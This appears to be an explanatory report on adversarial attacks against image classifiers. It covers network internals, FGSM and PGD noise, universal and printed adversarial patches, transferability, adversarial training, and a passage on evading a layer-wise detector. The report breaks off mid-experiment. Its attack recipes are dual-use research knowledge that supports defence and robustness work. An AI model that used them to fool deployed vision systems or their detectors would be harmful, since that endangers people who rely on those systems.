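# How adversarial patches and full-image noise change what an image classifier computes, and why they transfer differently

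## Image classifiers, their internal representations and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "toaster". Most are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the constants in these steps, called weights, using labelled photographs. The usual training collection is ImageNet, with about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. An adversarial perturbation is a change calculated to make the classifier mislabel a picture that a person would still label correctly.

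Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that changes too faint for the eye to see can make deep image classifiers mislabel a picture. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made the first patch that works in any scene, a printed sticker. Placed on a table near a banana, it took a classifier from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% confidence in "toaster". Full-image noise may change every pixel, but each by no more than a small fixed amount, whereas an adversarial patch changes only one small region but may give the pixels there any value. The effect of either attack inside a network depends on how the network combines information from different parts of the picture, which the two common designs do differently.

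### One image through a convolutional network

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of image classifiers whose smallest ImageNet model is ResNet-18. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers.

The first layer holds 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels by 3 colours. The network lays it over one spot of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. (ResNet also rescales the sum before this last step.) Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the operation as

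$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^\top x_{i,j},\ 0)$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the piece of the input centred on position $(i,j)$ and $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$. A large result means that the spot matches the filter's pattern. Sliding the filter across the picture two pixels at a time gives a grid of 112 by 112 results, and 64 filters give 64 such grids. Stacked together they form a feature map: a grid of positions, each holding a vector of 64 numbers.

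Each later layer applies its filters to the previous layer's feature map. The grid shrinks to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side, while the vector at each position grows from 64 numbers to 512. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this decrease in resolution and increase in channels (the entries of the vector) as common to the convolutional designs it covers. The layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds its result to its own input, $y = F(x) + x$, so it only has to compute a correction. Because filters are small, a change to one pixel at first alters only the few positions whose filters cover it, then spreads outward layer by layer. A position's effective receptive field is the part of the picture that influences it in practice.

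The network then applies global average pooling, which Lin and colleagues introduced, to average the 49 vectors of the last map into a single vector of 512 numbers. Lin and colleagues point out that this sums out the spatial information, so an object can move within the frame without much effect on the result. Averaging gives each position the same weight, 1/49, but its weakness is that it doesn't limit the length of the vector at any position. If 48 positions each hold the same vector of length 1 and the last holds a vector of length 48 pointing in a different direction, the last position contributes as much to the average as the other 48 combined.

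The last layer stores one weight vector for each of the 1,000 classes. It computes a score, or logit, for each class by multiplying the pooled vector by that class's weight vector, entry by entry, and summing the products. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### One image through a vision transformer

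*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which has almost none of this built-in locality. The network cuts the picture into squares, which the literature also calls "patches"; this report calls them squares to avoid confusion with adversarial patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ cut into squares of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ squares, so a 224×224-pixel image with 16-pixel squares gives 196. The network flattens each square into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix. The product is a token, the vector that represents the square from then on. In ViT-Base, the smallest standard model, a token has 768 entries through all 12 layers.

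The network adds a learned position vector to each token because nothing else records where in the picture its square came from. It also puts an extra token, called the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token does not represent any square and starts out the same for every image.

Tokens exchange information through attention, a rule from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer for machine translation. From each token the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, divides by a constant, and passes the results through a softmax. This gives one positive weight per token, and the weights sum to one. The output is the average of all the values under these weights. For all tokens at once,

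$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = Av$$

where $D_h$ is the length of a query, 64 in ViT-Base. Twelve of these operations, called heads, run side by side, and the layer combines their outputs. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token, as a residual block does.

After the last layer, the network computes the class scores from the class token alone and does not use the other 196 tokens. So a square can affect the scores only through information that attention passes to the class token in one of the layers.

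Attention and average pooling both compute averages, but pooling uses fixed weights, while the weights in attention depend on the image. An attacker can therefore change both the values that attention averages and how much each one counts. Attention can also combine information from distant parts of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers of a vision transformer already spread their weight over most of the image, while others concentrate on nearby regions. No filter in the first layer of a ResNet covers that much of the image.

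### Activations as vectors

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given image. Together they form a vector, which represents the image as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The pooled output of ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, and a single ViT-Base token has 768. Most measurements that compare patches with noise are made on such vectors, using two quantities.

One is length, or norm: the square root of the sum of the squared entries. At a single position of a feature map it has its own name, the feature norm. The other is the angle between two vectors, usually given as its cosine,

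$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In spaces this large, two directions picked at random are nearly at right angles. With 512 dimensions the cosine typically lands within about 0.04 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3, which would mean little on a sheet of paper, is far from chance.

The class score depends on both the length and the direction of the pooled vector $h$. If $w_c$ is the weight vector of class $c$, the score is $w_c \cdot h = \|w_c\|\,\|h\|\cos(w_c,h)$, plus a constant in many networks. Leaving the constants aside, doubling the length of $h$ doubles every score, which makes the network more confident but cannot change which class comes first. Only a change in the direction of $h$ can do that. In the feature map one layer earlier, lengthening the vector at a single position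 can change the direction of $h$, because it turns the average towards that vector.

A direction can also stand for something. Szegedy and colleagues reported, alongside adversarial examples, that they found no distinction between single high-level units and random combinations of them, which suggests that meaning does not sit in individual entries of the vector. The modern version is the linear representation hypothesis. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, state it as

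$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

where each $v_j$ is the direction of one feature, that is, one meaningful property of the input, and $a_j(x)$ is the strength of that property in picture $x$. It remains a hypothesis. The examples they cite in its favour (the language of a text, the state of a board game, geographic locations) come from outside image classification. For the last layer of a classifier much less is in doubt, because the class directions $w_c$ are there to read in the weights. ResNet-18 has 1,000 of them in 512 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another, a crowding known as superposition.

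The latent perturbation is the change an attack causes in a layer's activation vector, $\Delta h = h_{\text{attacked}} - h_{\text{clean}}$. Its norm measures the size of the change, and its cosine with a class direction measures how closely the change points towards that class.

### How a gradient finds a perturbation

Training reduces a loss, a single number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training then changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker uses the same method but holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value.

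Write $g_i$ for the gradient at pixel value $i$ and $\delta_i$ for the change the attacker makes there. For small changes the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the best choice is to move every value by the full $\varepsilon$, up where $g_i$ is positive and down where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

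$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

with $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the picture and $y$ for its correct label. In their best-known example a single such step, no larger than the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image can record, turned a panda into a gibbon for the classifier.

The approximation holds only near the original picture, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

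1. Start from the picture plus random noise within the limit $\varepsilon$.
2. Run the network on the current picture and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to get the gradient at every pixel value.
4. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, or outside the valid brightness range. This is the projection.
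6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is used up.

In one line,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ the projection. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2. A pixel value of 120 may then end up anywhere between 112 and 128. If it starts at 117 and its gradient stays positive, it climbs by twos to 127, and the projection stops it at 128.

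They also restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around the same picture. The final losses were tightly clustered, but the perturbations were far apart and nearly at right angles to one another. So a picture has many different perturbations that do about the same damage, and PGD returns whichever one lies uphill of its starting point. The consistency of the final losses is the main reason to trust PGD as a test, but PGD can fail. When they capped the perturbation's overall length instead of the change to each pixel, PGD found almost no perturbations that fooled one of their networks for handwritten digits, while an attack that uses no gradients succeeded. They suspect the network had learned to threshold its input, which leaves PGD without a useful gradient to follow.

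Several other attacks are similar to PGD. FGSM takes a single step of full size. The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), is PGD without the random start. The attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) instead search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. Their perturbations were 2 to 10 times smaller than those of earlier methods. Many later papers use only the loss from these attacks, which is the gap between the scores of the correct class and a wrong one, and run PGD on it. Brown and colleagues also made their patch by following gradients, averaged over many pictures and placements.

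### Targets, source models and victim models

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce one the attacker has chosen. PGD becomes targeted when the chosen class replaces $y$ and the step is subtracted instead of added, so that the loss for the chosen class falls. The targeted success rate is the share of attacked images that the model assigns to that class. It is a stricter measure than the untargeted rate. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, which are separate classes in ImageNet, so an untargeted attack that swaps one for the other counts as a success. Untargeted and targeted rates are therefore not comparable, even for the same perturbation on the same model.

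All the methods above are white-box attacks, because they need the model's weights to compute a gradient. An attacker without the weights of the target, called the victim model, can compute a perturbation using the gradients of another model, called the source model, and try it on the victim. The perturbation transfers if it succeeds on a victim that was not used to make it.

How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the network used to compute it. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been hardened against noise and classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Seven-step PGD cut its accuracy to 50.0% when computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when computed on a second network built and hardened the same way from a different random start, and to only 86.0% when computed on a copy with ordinary training. Transfer between two networks can also be stronger in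 one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues passed FGSM images of handwritten digits between an ordinary network and a hardened one. Images made on the ordinary network gave the hardened one an error rate of 19.6%, while images made on the hardened network gave the ordinary one an error rate of 40.9%.

### Adversarial training

The hardening in both cases was adversarial training: attack the network while it trains, and train it to give the correct label anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical in 2014, because FGSM is cheap enough to run at every training step, and the error rate of their digit network on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the goal in general form,

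$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

in words: choose the weights that make the average loss as small as possible when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each picture.

The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack, which generates the training images. In 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained on FGSM images had 95.1% accuracy against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD. It had learned to handle little beyond the narrow set of images that FGSM produces. Training against PGD gave 45.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 3.5% for ordinary training, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

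The training also covers only the perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. A network trained on changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel has not been trained on patches, whose pixels can take any value. Brown and colleagues gave this as a reason to doubt that defences against faint noise would stop a patch.

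## What separates a patch from full-image noise

An attack needs a rule about which changes are allowed, because an attacker free to change everything could replace a photograph of a banana with one of a toaster. Noise is limited in strength and a patch is limited in area, but the attacks researchers compare under these names usually differ in other ways too.

### The two sets of permitted images

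Scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so that a 224 by 224 colour picture is a vector $x$ of $d = 150{,}528$ numbers. The set for noise is a norm ball: all pictures within a fixed distance of $x$. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write a targeted attack inside such a ball as

$$\max_{x'}\ \log P(y_t\mid x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_p<\varepsilon,\quad x'\in[0,1]^d$$

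where $y_t$ is the attacker's chosen class and $p$ selects the measure of distance. For $p=\infty$ the distance is the largest change to any single value, for $p=2$ it is the Euclidean length of the change, and for $p=1$ it is the sum of the absolute changes. A common choice for noise is $p=\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The ball is then a tiny cube around the picture, 16/255 wide in each of 150,528 dimensions.

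A patch needs a mask $m$, which is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and content $z$ with any values from 0 to 1:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot z$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Inside the mask, the patch replaces the original image, so its pixel values are the same on every background, whereas noise combines with the image underneath. *CertMask* (2025), a paper on defending against patches, uses this formula for patches with any content in any position and assumes only that the defender knows the patch's size. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) drops that assumption.

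A 50 by 50 patch fits into the picture at 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions. Most tests try only one or a few, such as a corner or the centre, a practice that *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) criticises. At any one position, the attacker can set 7,500 values freely and must leave the other 143,028 unchanged. Full-image noise can produce the same picture as a patch only when the patch changes no value by more than 8/255.

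An attack's area and strength can be set separately. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) turns its patch attack into a noise attack by expanding the mask to the whole image and capping each change at 8/255. An attacker could also keep the small mask and add the cap, which would give faint noise in one region.

### Computing a patch that works anywhere

Brown and colleagues define an operator $A(p,x,l,t)$ that rotates and rescales a patch $p$ according to $t$ and then pastes it into picture $x$ at location $l$. Their patch is

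$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ t\sim T,\ l\sim L}\big[\log\Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

in words: the patch with the highest average log-probability of the target class $\hat y$ over random pictures, transformations and locations. Averaging over pictures makes the patch universal. Averaging over transformations and locations makes it survive movement, and without this it can be very fragile: when Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, computed patches for one picture and one position, a shift of a single pixel was enough to stop them working.

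In practice the attack estimates the average from random samples. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten 50 by 50 pixel patches this way, one for each of ten target classes, using 20 training pictures per patch. In every pass they drew a random rotation of up to 22.5 degrees and a random shift of up to 68 pixels from the centre, pasted the patch into the pictures, and backpropagated the loss through the pasting step to the patch's pixels. Across the 5,000 passes, gradients from other angles and positions tend to cancel any detail that helps the attack at only one angle or position.

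Athalye and colleagues had introduced this averaging, which they called Expectation Over Transformation, for changes to whole pictures and objects. Ordinary noise often stops fooling the classifier after a slight rotation or a change of lighting. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness change and added noise. On average, the classifier output the attacker's class 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface, which the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball, which it labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100.

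Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider range of transformations. Their simulated 3D objects differed from the originals by about a hundred times as much per pixel as their flat pictures did. So an attack that has to survive movement will usually be stronger per pixel, even if nobody intended that.

Brown and colleagues trained patches on five ImageNet networks at once, on a single network, and on four networks to attack a fifth. They tested each patch size on 400 random pictures, at random positions. Karmon and colleagues summarise these results as showing that, with access to the network, a patch has to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed in about 90% of the tests, while a patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign has to cover about 35%. A printed patch also had some effect on a phone app that Brown and colleagues had not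 trained on, but only when it filled a large part of the view.

Brown and colleagues' doubts about defences against faint noise were partly justified. When Pintor and colleagues pasted their patches into test pictures, accuracy fell by 13 to 15.5 percentage points for three networks adversarially trained against noise, and by 20 to 28 points for three ordinary networks. The adversarially trained networks gave the attacker's chosen class for at most 0.5% of pictures, compared with 1.7% to 10.6% for the ordinary ones. So the training helped, though less than it does against noise. But all the patches were computed on three other networks, and a patch computed on an adversarially trained network might work much better against that network.

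### Four differences at once

The usual comparison is between PGD noise and a patch like the toaster sticker. The noise covers the whole picture, changes each pixel value slightly, is made for one picture, and only has to work on that exact file. The sticker covers a small region, changes it strongly, and has to work in any scene after someone has printed, moved and resized it. If the two have different effects inside a network, this comparison alone cannot show which of the four differences is responsible.

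Some attacks differ from ordinary full-image noise in fewer ways than a typical patch does. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) presents a single faint noise pattern that works on most pictures. *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the change faint but confines it to the region that matters most for the correct class. *Sparse-RS* (2020) makes strong 20 by 20 pixel patches for single pictures.

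Physical attacks vary just as much. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts small dots on the camera lens, which appear as translucent spots in every photograph. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) makes semi-transparent patches. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) places plain black or white stickers at the same spot on every traffic sign. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack on road signs that keeps working as the camera's distance and angle change.

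| | One picture, fixed position | One picture or object, many views | Any picture, fixed position | Any picture, many positions or views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, limited change | PGD noise | Robust pictures of Athalye and colleagues | Universal noise of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | (see below) |
| Small region, limited change | Masked noise of Qian and colleagues | Printed turtle of Athalye and colleagues | Lens dots of *Adversarial camera stickers* | Semi-transparent patches of *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* |
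| Small region, free change | 20 by 20 patches of *Sparse-RS* | Road-sign attack in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* | Traffic-sign stickers of *Adversarial Universal Stickers* | Toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues |

Some of these examples fit loosely. The turtle's alteration, for instance, covers the whole object and counts as a small region only because it leaves the background unchanged. An example for the empty cell would need a faint pattern over the entire view of any scene. The lens dots come closest, but they cover only parts of the view. There is no row for unrestricted changes to the whole picture, because they would allow swapping in a different photograph.

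A fifth difference, also missing from the table, is whether the changed pixels are grouped together. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) changes 5% of the pixels, by up to the full brightness range. It scatters these changes across the picture in single pixels or small squares, while a 50 by 50 patch covers the same area in one block.

### Which attack is larger

An attack that changes $k$ values by $c$ each has a total absolute change of $kc$ and a Euclidean length of $c\sqrt{k}$. The table compares noise that changes every value by the maximum allowed with a 50 by 50 patch that changes every value by 0.5. For a strong patch, 0.5 is reasonable because any value between 0 and 1 can move by at least that much in one direction.

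| | Noise of 8/255 on the whole picture | 50 by 50 patch, changes of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 150,528 | 7,500 |
| Largest single change | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| Total absolute change | about 4,720 | 3,750 |
| Euclidean length | about 12 | about 43 |

The noise is larger by two of these measures and the patch by the other two. Euclidean length squares each change before adding, so a few big changes count for more than many small ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the average length of an ImageNet picture as about 50,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 196 on the scale used here. The noise has about 6% of that length and the patch about 22%.

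The ranking also depends on the patch's size. With changes of 0.5, a square patch 15 to 56 pixels wide has a greater length than the noise but a smaller total. From 57 pixels upward, it exceeds the noise on both. *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes widths of 70 to 90 pixels as standard in the literature. Patches of that size cover 10% to 16% of the picture. Many published comparisons therefore set noise against a patch that is larger by every measure except the number of values it changes.

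None of the four measures captures a perturbation's effect on the network. For small changes, the approximation behind FGSM estimates that effect as the sum of each value's gradient times its change. If the gradient were equally strong everywhere and the attacker followed its sign, the effect would be proportional to the total absolute change, and the noise would have about a quarter more effect than the 50 by 50 patch. In a real network, some regions matter far more than others, which favours a well-placed patch. The approximation also does not hold for changes as large as 0.5, so a patch's effect has to be measured.

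### Cases that test the definitions

The smallest possible patch is one pixel. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) limits how many pixels may change, but not how much each one changes. Its search uses no gradients. It starts with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, and for up to 100 rounds it recombines them and uses the network's output probabilities to choose which to keep. Under the mask formula, the result is a 1 by 1 patch for a single picture.

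Brown and colleagues cite this attack as fooling classifiers on most CIFAR-10 pictures. The success rates behind that claim, 64% to 73% for three networks, come from a version of the test set whose pictures may already be rotated, blurred or otherwise altered. On the original pictures, under tighter conditions, Su and colleagues fooled the three networks on only 23% to 35%. On ImageNet the rate was 16%.

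Changing all three colour values of one pixel by the full range gives a Euclidean length of 1.73, almost the same as the 1.74 for noise of 8/255 on a whole 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture. Yet PGD with that noise limit left an ordinary network with only 3.5% accuracy in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. The networks and search methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but Euclidean length does not seem to decide success here. The total absolute changes are far apart, at 3 for the pixel and 96 for the noise. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also points out that a network weak to one attack need not be weak to the other.

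Invisible patches are a harder case, because many people would define a patch as the attack one can see. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, make patches that cover 14% of the picture, have no cap on pixel changes, and are still very hard to spot. Their method first chooses a location by scoring every possible position:

$$G(i,j)=\sum_{(k,l)\,\in\,\text{patch at }(i,j)}\frac{J(k,l)}{\mathrm{Sens}(k,l)}$$

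$J$ measures how much each part of the picture supports the correct class. $\mathrm{Sens}$ estimates how easily a person would notice a change there, and is high in smooth areas and low in textured ones. The best location therefore strongly supports the correct class and has enough texture to hide large changes.

The patch starts as a copy of the pixels already there. Its loss rewards the target class, penalises the correct class, and adds a penalty for visible differences, weighted by $\mathrm{Sens}$. Each update multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, so the pixel gets brighter or darker but keeps its basic colour. The updates stop when the network gives the target class 90% confidence, or after 1,000 steps.

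With "toaster" as the target, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures for each of four networks, two convolutional and two transformers. Dutta and Zhang then showed 20 pairs of clean and attacked pictures to each of 28 people with a background in machine learning. The viewers correctly picked out the IAP picture 4.2% of the time. Half of the pairs instead contained patches made by PGD inside a mask, with every change capped at 16/255, and viewers spotted 94.5% of those.

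So capping the change to each pixel did not make a patch invisible, and people missed the patches that had no cap. IAP also succeeded against six patch defences 79% to 100% of the time, probably because such defences tend to look for a conspicuous region. But its success rate on one of the transformers fell to 72% when the patch covered only 2% of the picture.

IAP meets the formal definition of a patch. But each one is made for one image and one position, so it shares only two of the toaster sticker's four differences from PGD noise, the small area and the unrestricted pixel values. Dutta and Zhang had to train a separate version for printing, which started from a picture of a sticker and worked at several positions. The printed version caused a wrong label in 70% of photographs of five kinds of object.

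A photograph of a real toaster, pasted into the picture, also satisfies the patch formula, but it is a poor example of an adversarial perturbation because "toaster" is a fair label for a picture that contains one. Brown and colleagues used such a photograph as their control. The control matters because calculated patches often look somewhat like a miniature of the target class, as Karmon and colleagues noticed. If the photograph had worked as well as the patch, the attack would have been only a matter of adding a second object to a picture when the network can name just one. The photograph did much worse, so most of the patch's effect must come from something that an ordinary picture of the object lacks.

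## How full-image noise changes the output

### Many small changes that add up

Full-image noise usually moves each pixel value by no more than about 3% of the brightness range, yet it can reverse a confident prediction. Much of the explanation is plain addition. Let $s$ be the score of the attacker's class minus the score of the correct class, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of $s$ at pixel value $i$. By the linear approximation behind FGSM, noise that follows the sign of the gradient changes $s$ by

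$$\Delta s \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

No term in the sum is negative, so none cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the total change in the score as $\varepsilon m n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the change to each pixel value, $m$ is the average size of the gradient's entries, and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The limit $\varepsilon$ does not depend on $n$, but the change in the score grows in proportion to it.

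Suppose that "banana" leads "toaster" by 4 points, which makes it about 55 times as probable, and that each of the 150,528 gradients has size 0.001. Changing a single pixel value from black to full brightness would then shift the gap by only a thousandth of a point. But noise of 8/255, with every sign chosen to favor "toaster", shifts the gap by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7 points, which puts "toaster" ahead. If the signs are random instead, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388, which leaves about 0.012 points. This is why random noise of the same strength can leave the classifier's answer unchanged.

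Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, a model for which the formula is exact. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the direction of the gradient's sign. They also trained networks on random noise of the same size as a substitute for adversarial training, but these networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images, about as many as a network with no such training (89.4%).

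The assumption of linearity is only partly true. A network made of filters that replace negative sums with zero is exactly linear as long as the same filters stay above zero, and its slope changes wherever one of them switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions, with more of these changes in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The strict version of the linear explanation is therefore false, but the change in the score is still a sum, $\sum_i \bar g_i\,\delta_i$, where $\bar g_i$ is the average gradient along the straight line from the clean picture to the attacked one. An attack works as long as these averages mostly keep the signs that the attacker used.

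### Growth from layer to layer

The sum above treats the network as a single step from pixels to scores. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how the change grows on the way. If $z_k$ is the output of layer $k$ and $D_k$ its number of entries, they compute

$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x_{\text{attacked}})-z_k(x_{\text{clean}})\|^2}{D_k},\qquad A_k=\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

so $d_k$ is the average squared change per activation, and $A_k$ is the factor by which it grows from one layer to the next. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) For each transition between layers they first estimated an upper bound on this growth from harmless changes, namely random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. They then checked how often four kinds of attack exceeded it, in four convolutional networks on each of three picture collections.

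On average, 87.5% of attacked pictures exceeded the bound at one or more transitions, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. The growth was also uneven, with the largest $A_k$ making up 70% of the sum of all $A_k$.

That 70% overstates the concentration, because growth multiplies from layer to layer rather than adds. If four transitions have factors of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the 10 makes up 63% of their sum. But the change grows 80-fold overall, and the three smaller factors multiply to 8, nearly as much as the large one. The comparison with crops and flips also favours the result somewhat. A crop or a flip changes the pixels a lot, so $d_0$ is already large and has less room to grow, while an attack starts with a tiny $d_0$ that must grow to change the label. Random noise, the third harmless change, is a fairer comparison.

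These attacks typically cause large jumps, but not always. Some pictures from the Carlini–Wagner attack and from AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, stayed within the bound at every transition, and Yun and colleagues say the pattern depends on the setting. They also used the pattern to build a detector, which learns from clean pictures to reconstruct the middle layers from the last one and gives a warning when the reconstruction is poor. The detector alone did badly against a version of PGD that also minimised the detector's score. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, 77% to 79% of the pictures both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. An attacker can often achieve both goals even though they conflict. On 99.8% of the pictures tested, the gradient for causing a mistake pointed partly against the gradient for keeping the reconstruction error low.

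As the change grows, it also becomes more specific to certain channels. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) ranked the channels of a late layer by their importance to each class, for instance by switching off one channel at a time and recording how far the class score fell. They attacked five CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. When the attack succeeded, activations fell in the channels important to the correct class, rose in those important to the class the network now chose, and barely changed in the rest. When the attack failed, activations fell in all channels.

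Part of this result was inevitable, since a successful attack must lower one class score relative to another. The small changes in the other channels were less predictable. However, all five networks were adversarially trained, and ordinary networks may behave differently.

### Brittle patterns in the data

Faint noise can have a large effect because many small pixel changes add up, but this doesn't explain why a trained network has gradients that an attacker can exploit in this way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the cause is in the training pictures, which contain patterns that predict the class but are too faint for people to notice, and that networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy.

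Their definitions are for two classes, with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has applied the worst allowed perturbation to each picture:

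$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. The definition depends on the set of allowed perturbations $\Delta$, so a feature that withstands noise of 8/255 may not withstand a patch.

A feature can predict the class very well and still be brittle. In a made-up example, each picture has 10,000 pixel values. In class A, half of the values are brighter by 0.01 and the other half are darker by 0.01. In class B, the pattern is reversed. Every value also varies at random by about 0.1, ten times as much as the pattern, so nobody could see the pattern. A feature that adds the values that are brighter in class A and subtracts the rest averages +100 for class A and −100 for class B. It varies by only about 10, so it identifies the class almost perfectly. An attacker who moves every value by 0.02 toward the other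 class's pattern shifts the feature by 200, which turns one class into the other. The feature's correlation with the label is 0.995 without the attack and −0.995 with it.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, even a brittle one. On this view, adversarial training works because the attack reverses brittle patterns during training, which makes them useless for predicting the label.

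Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist in real pictures by training a network on nothing else that could help it:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose a wrong class, say "cat".
2. Use targeted PGD on an ordinary network to add faint noise that makes this network answer "cat".
3. Store the result, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Do the same for the whole training set.
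5. Train a new network on these pictures and labels, then test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, every label in the new training set is wrong. In one version of the experiment, the wrong class is random. In a harder version, it depends on the correct class, so all dogs might be labeled "cat" and all cats "ship". A network could then predict the training labels perfectly from the visible content of the pictures, but it would get nearly every test picture wrong.

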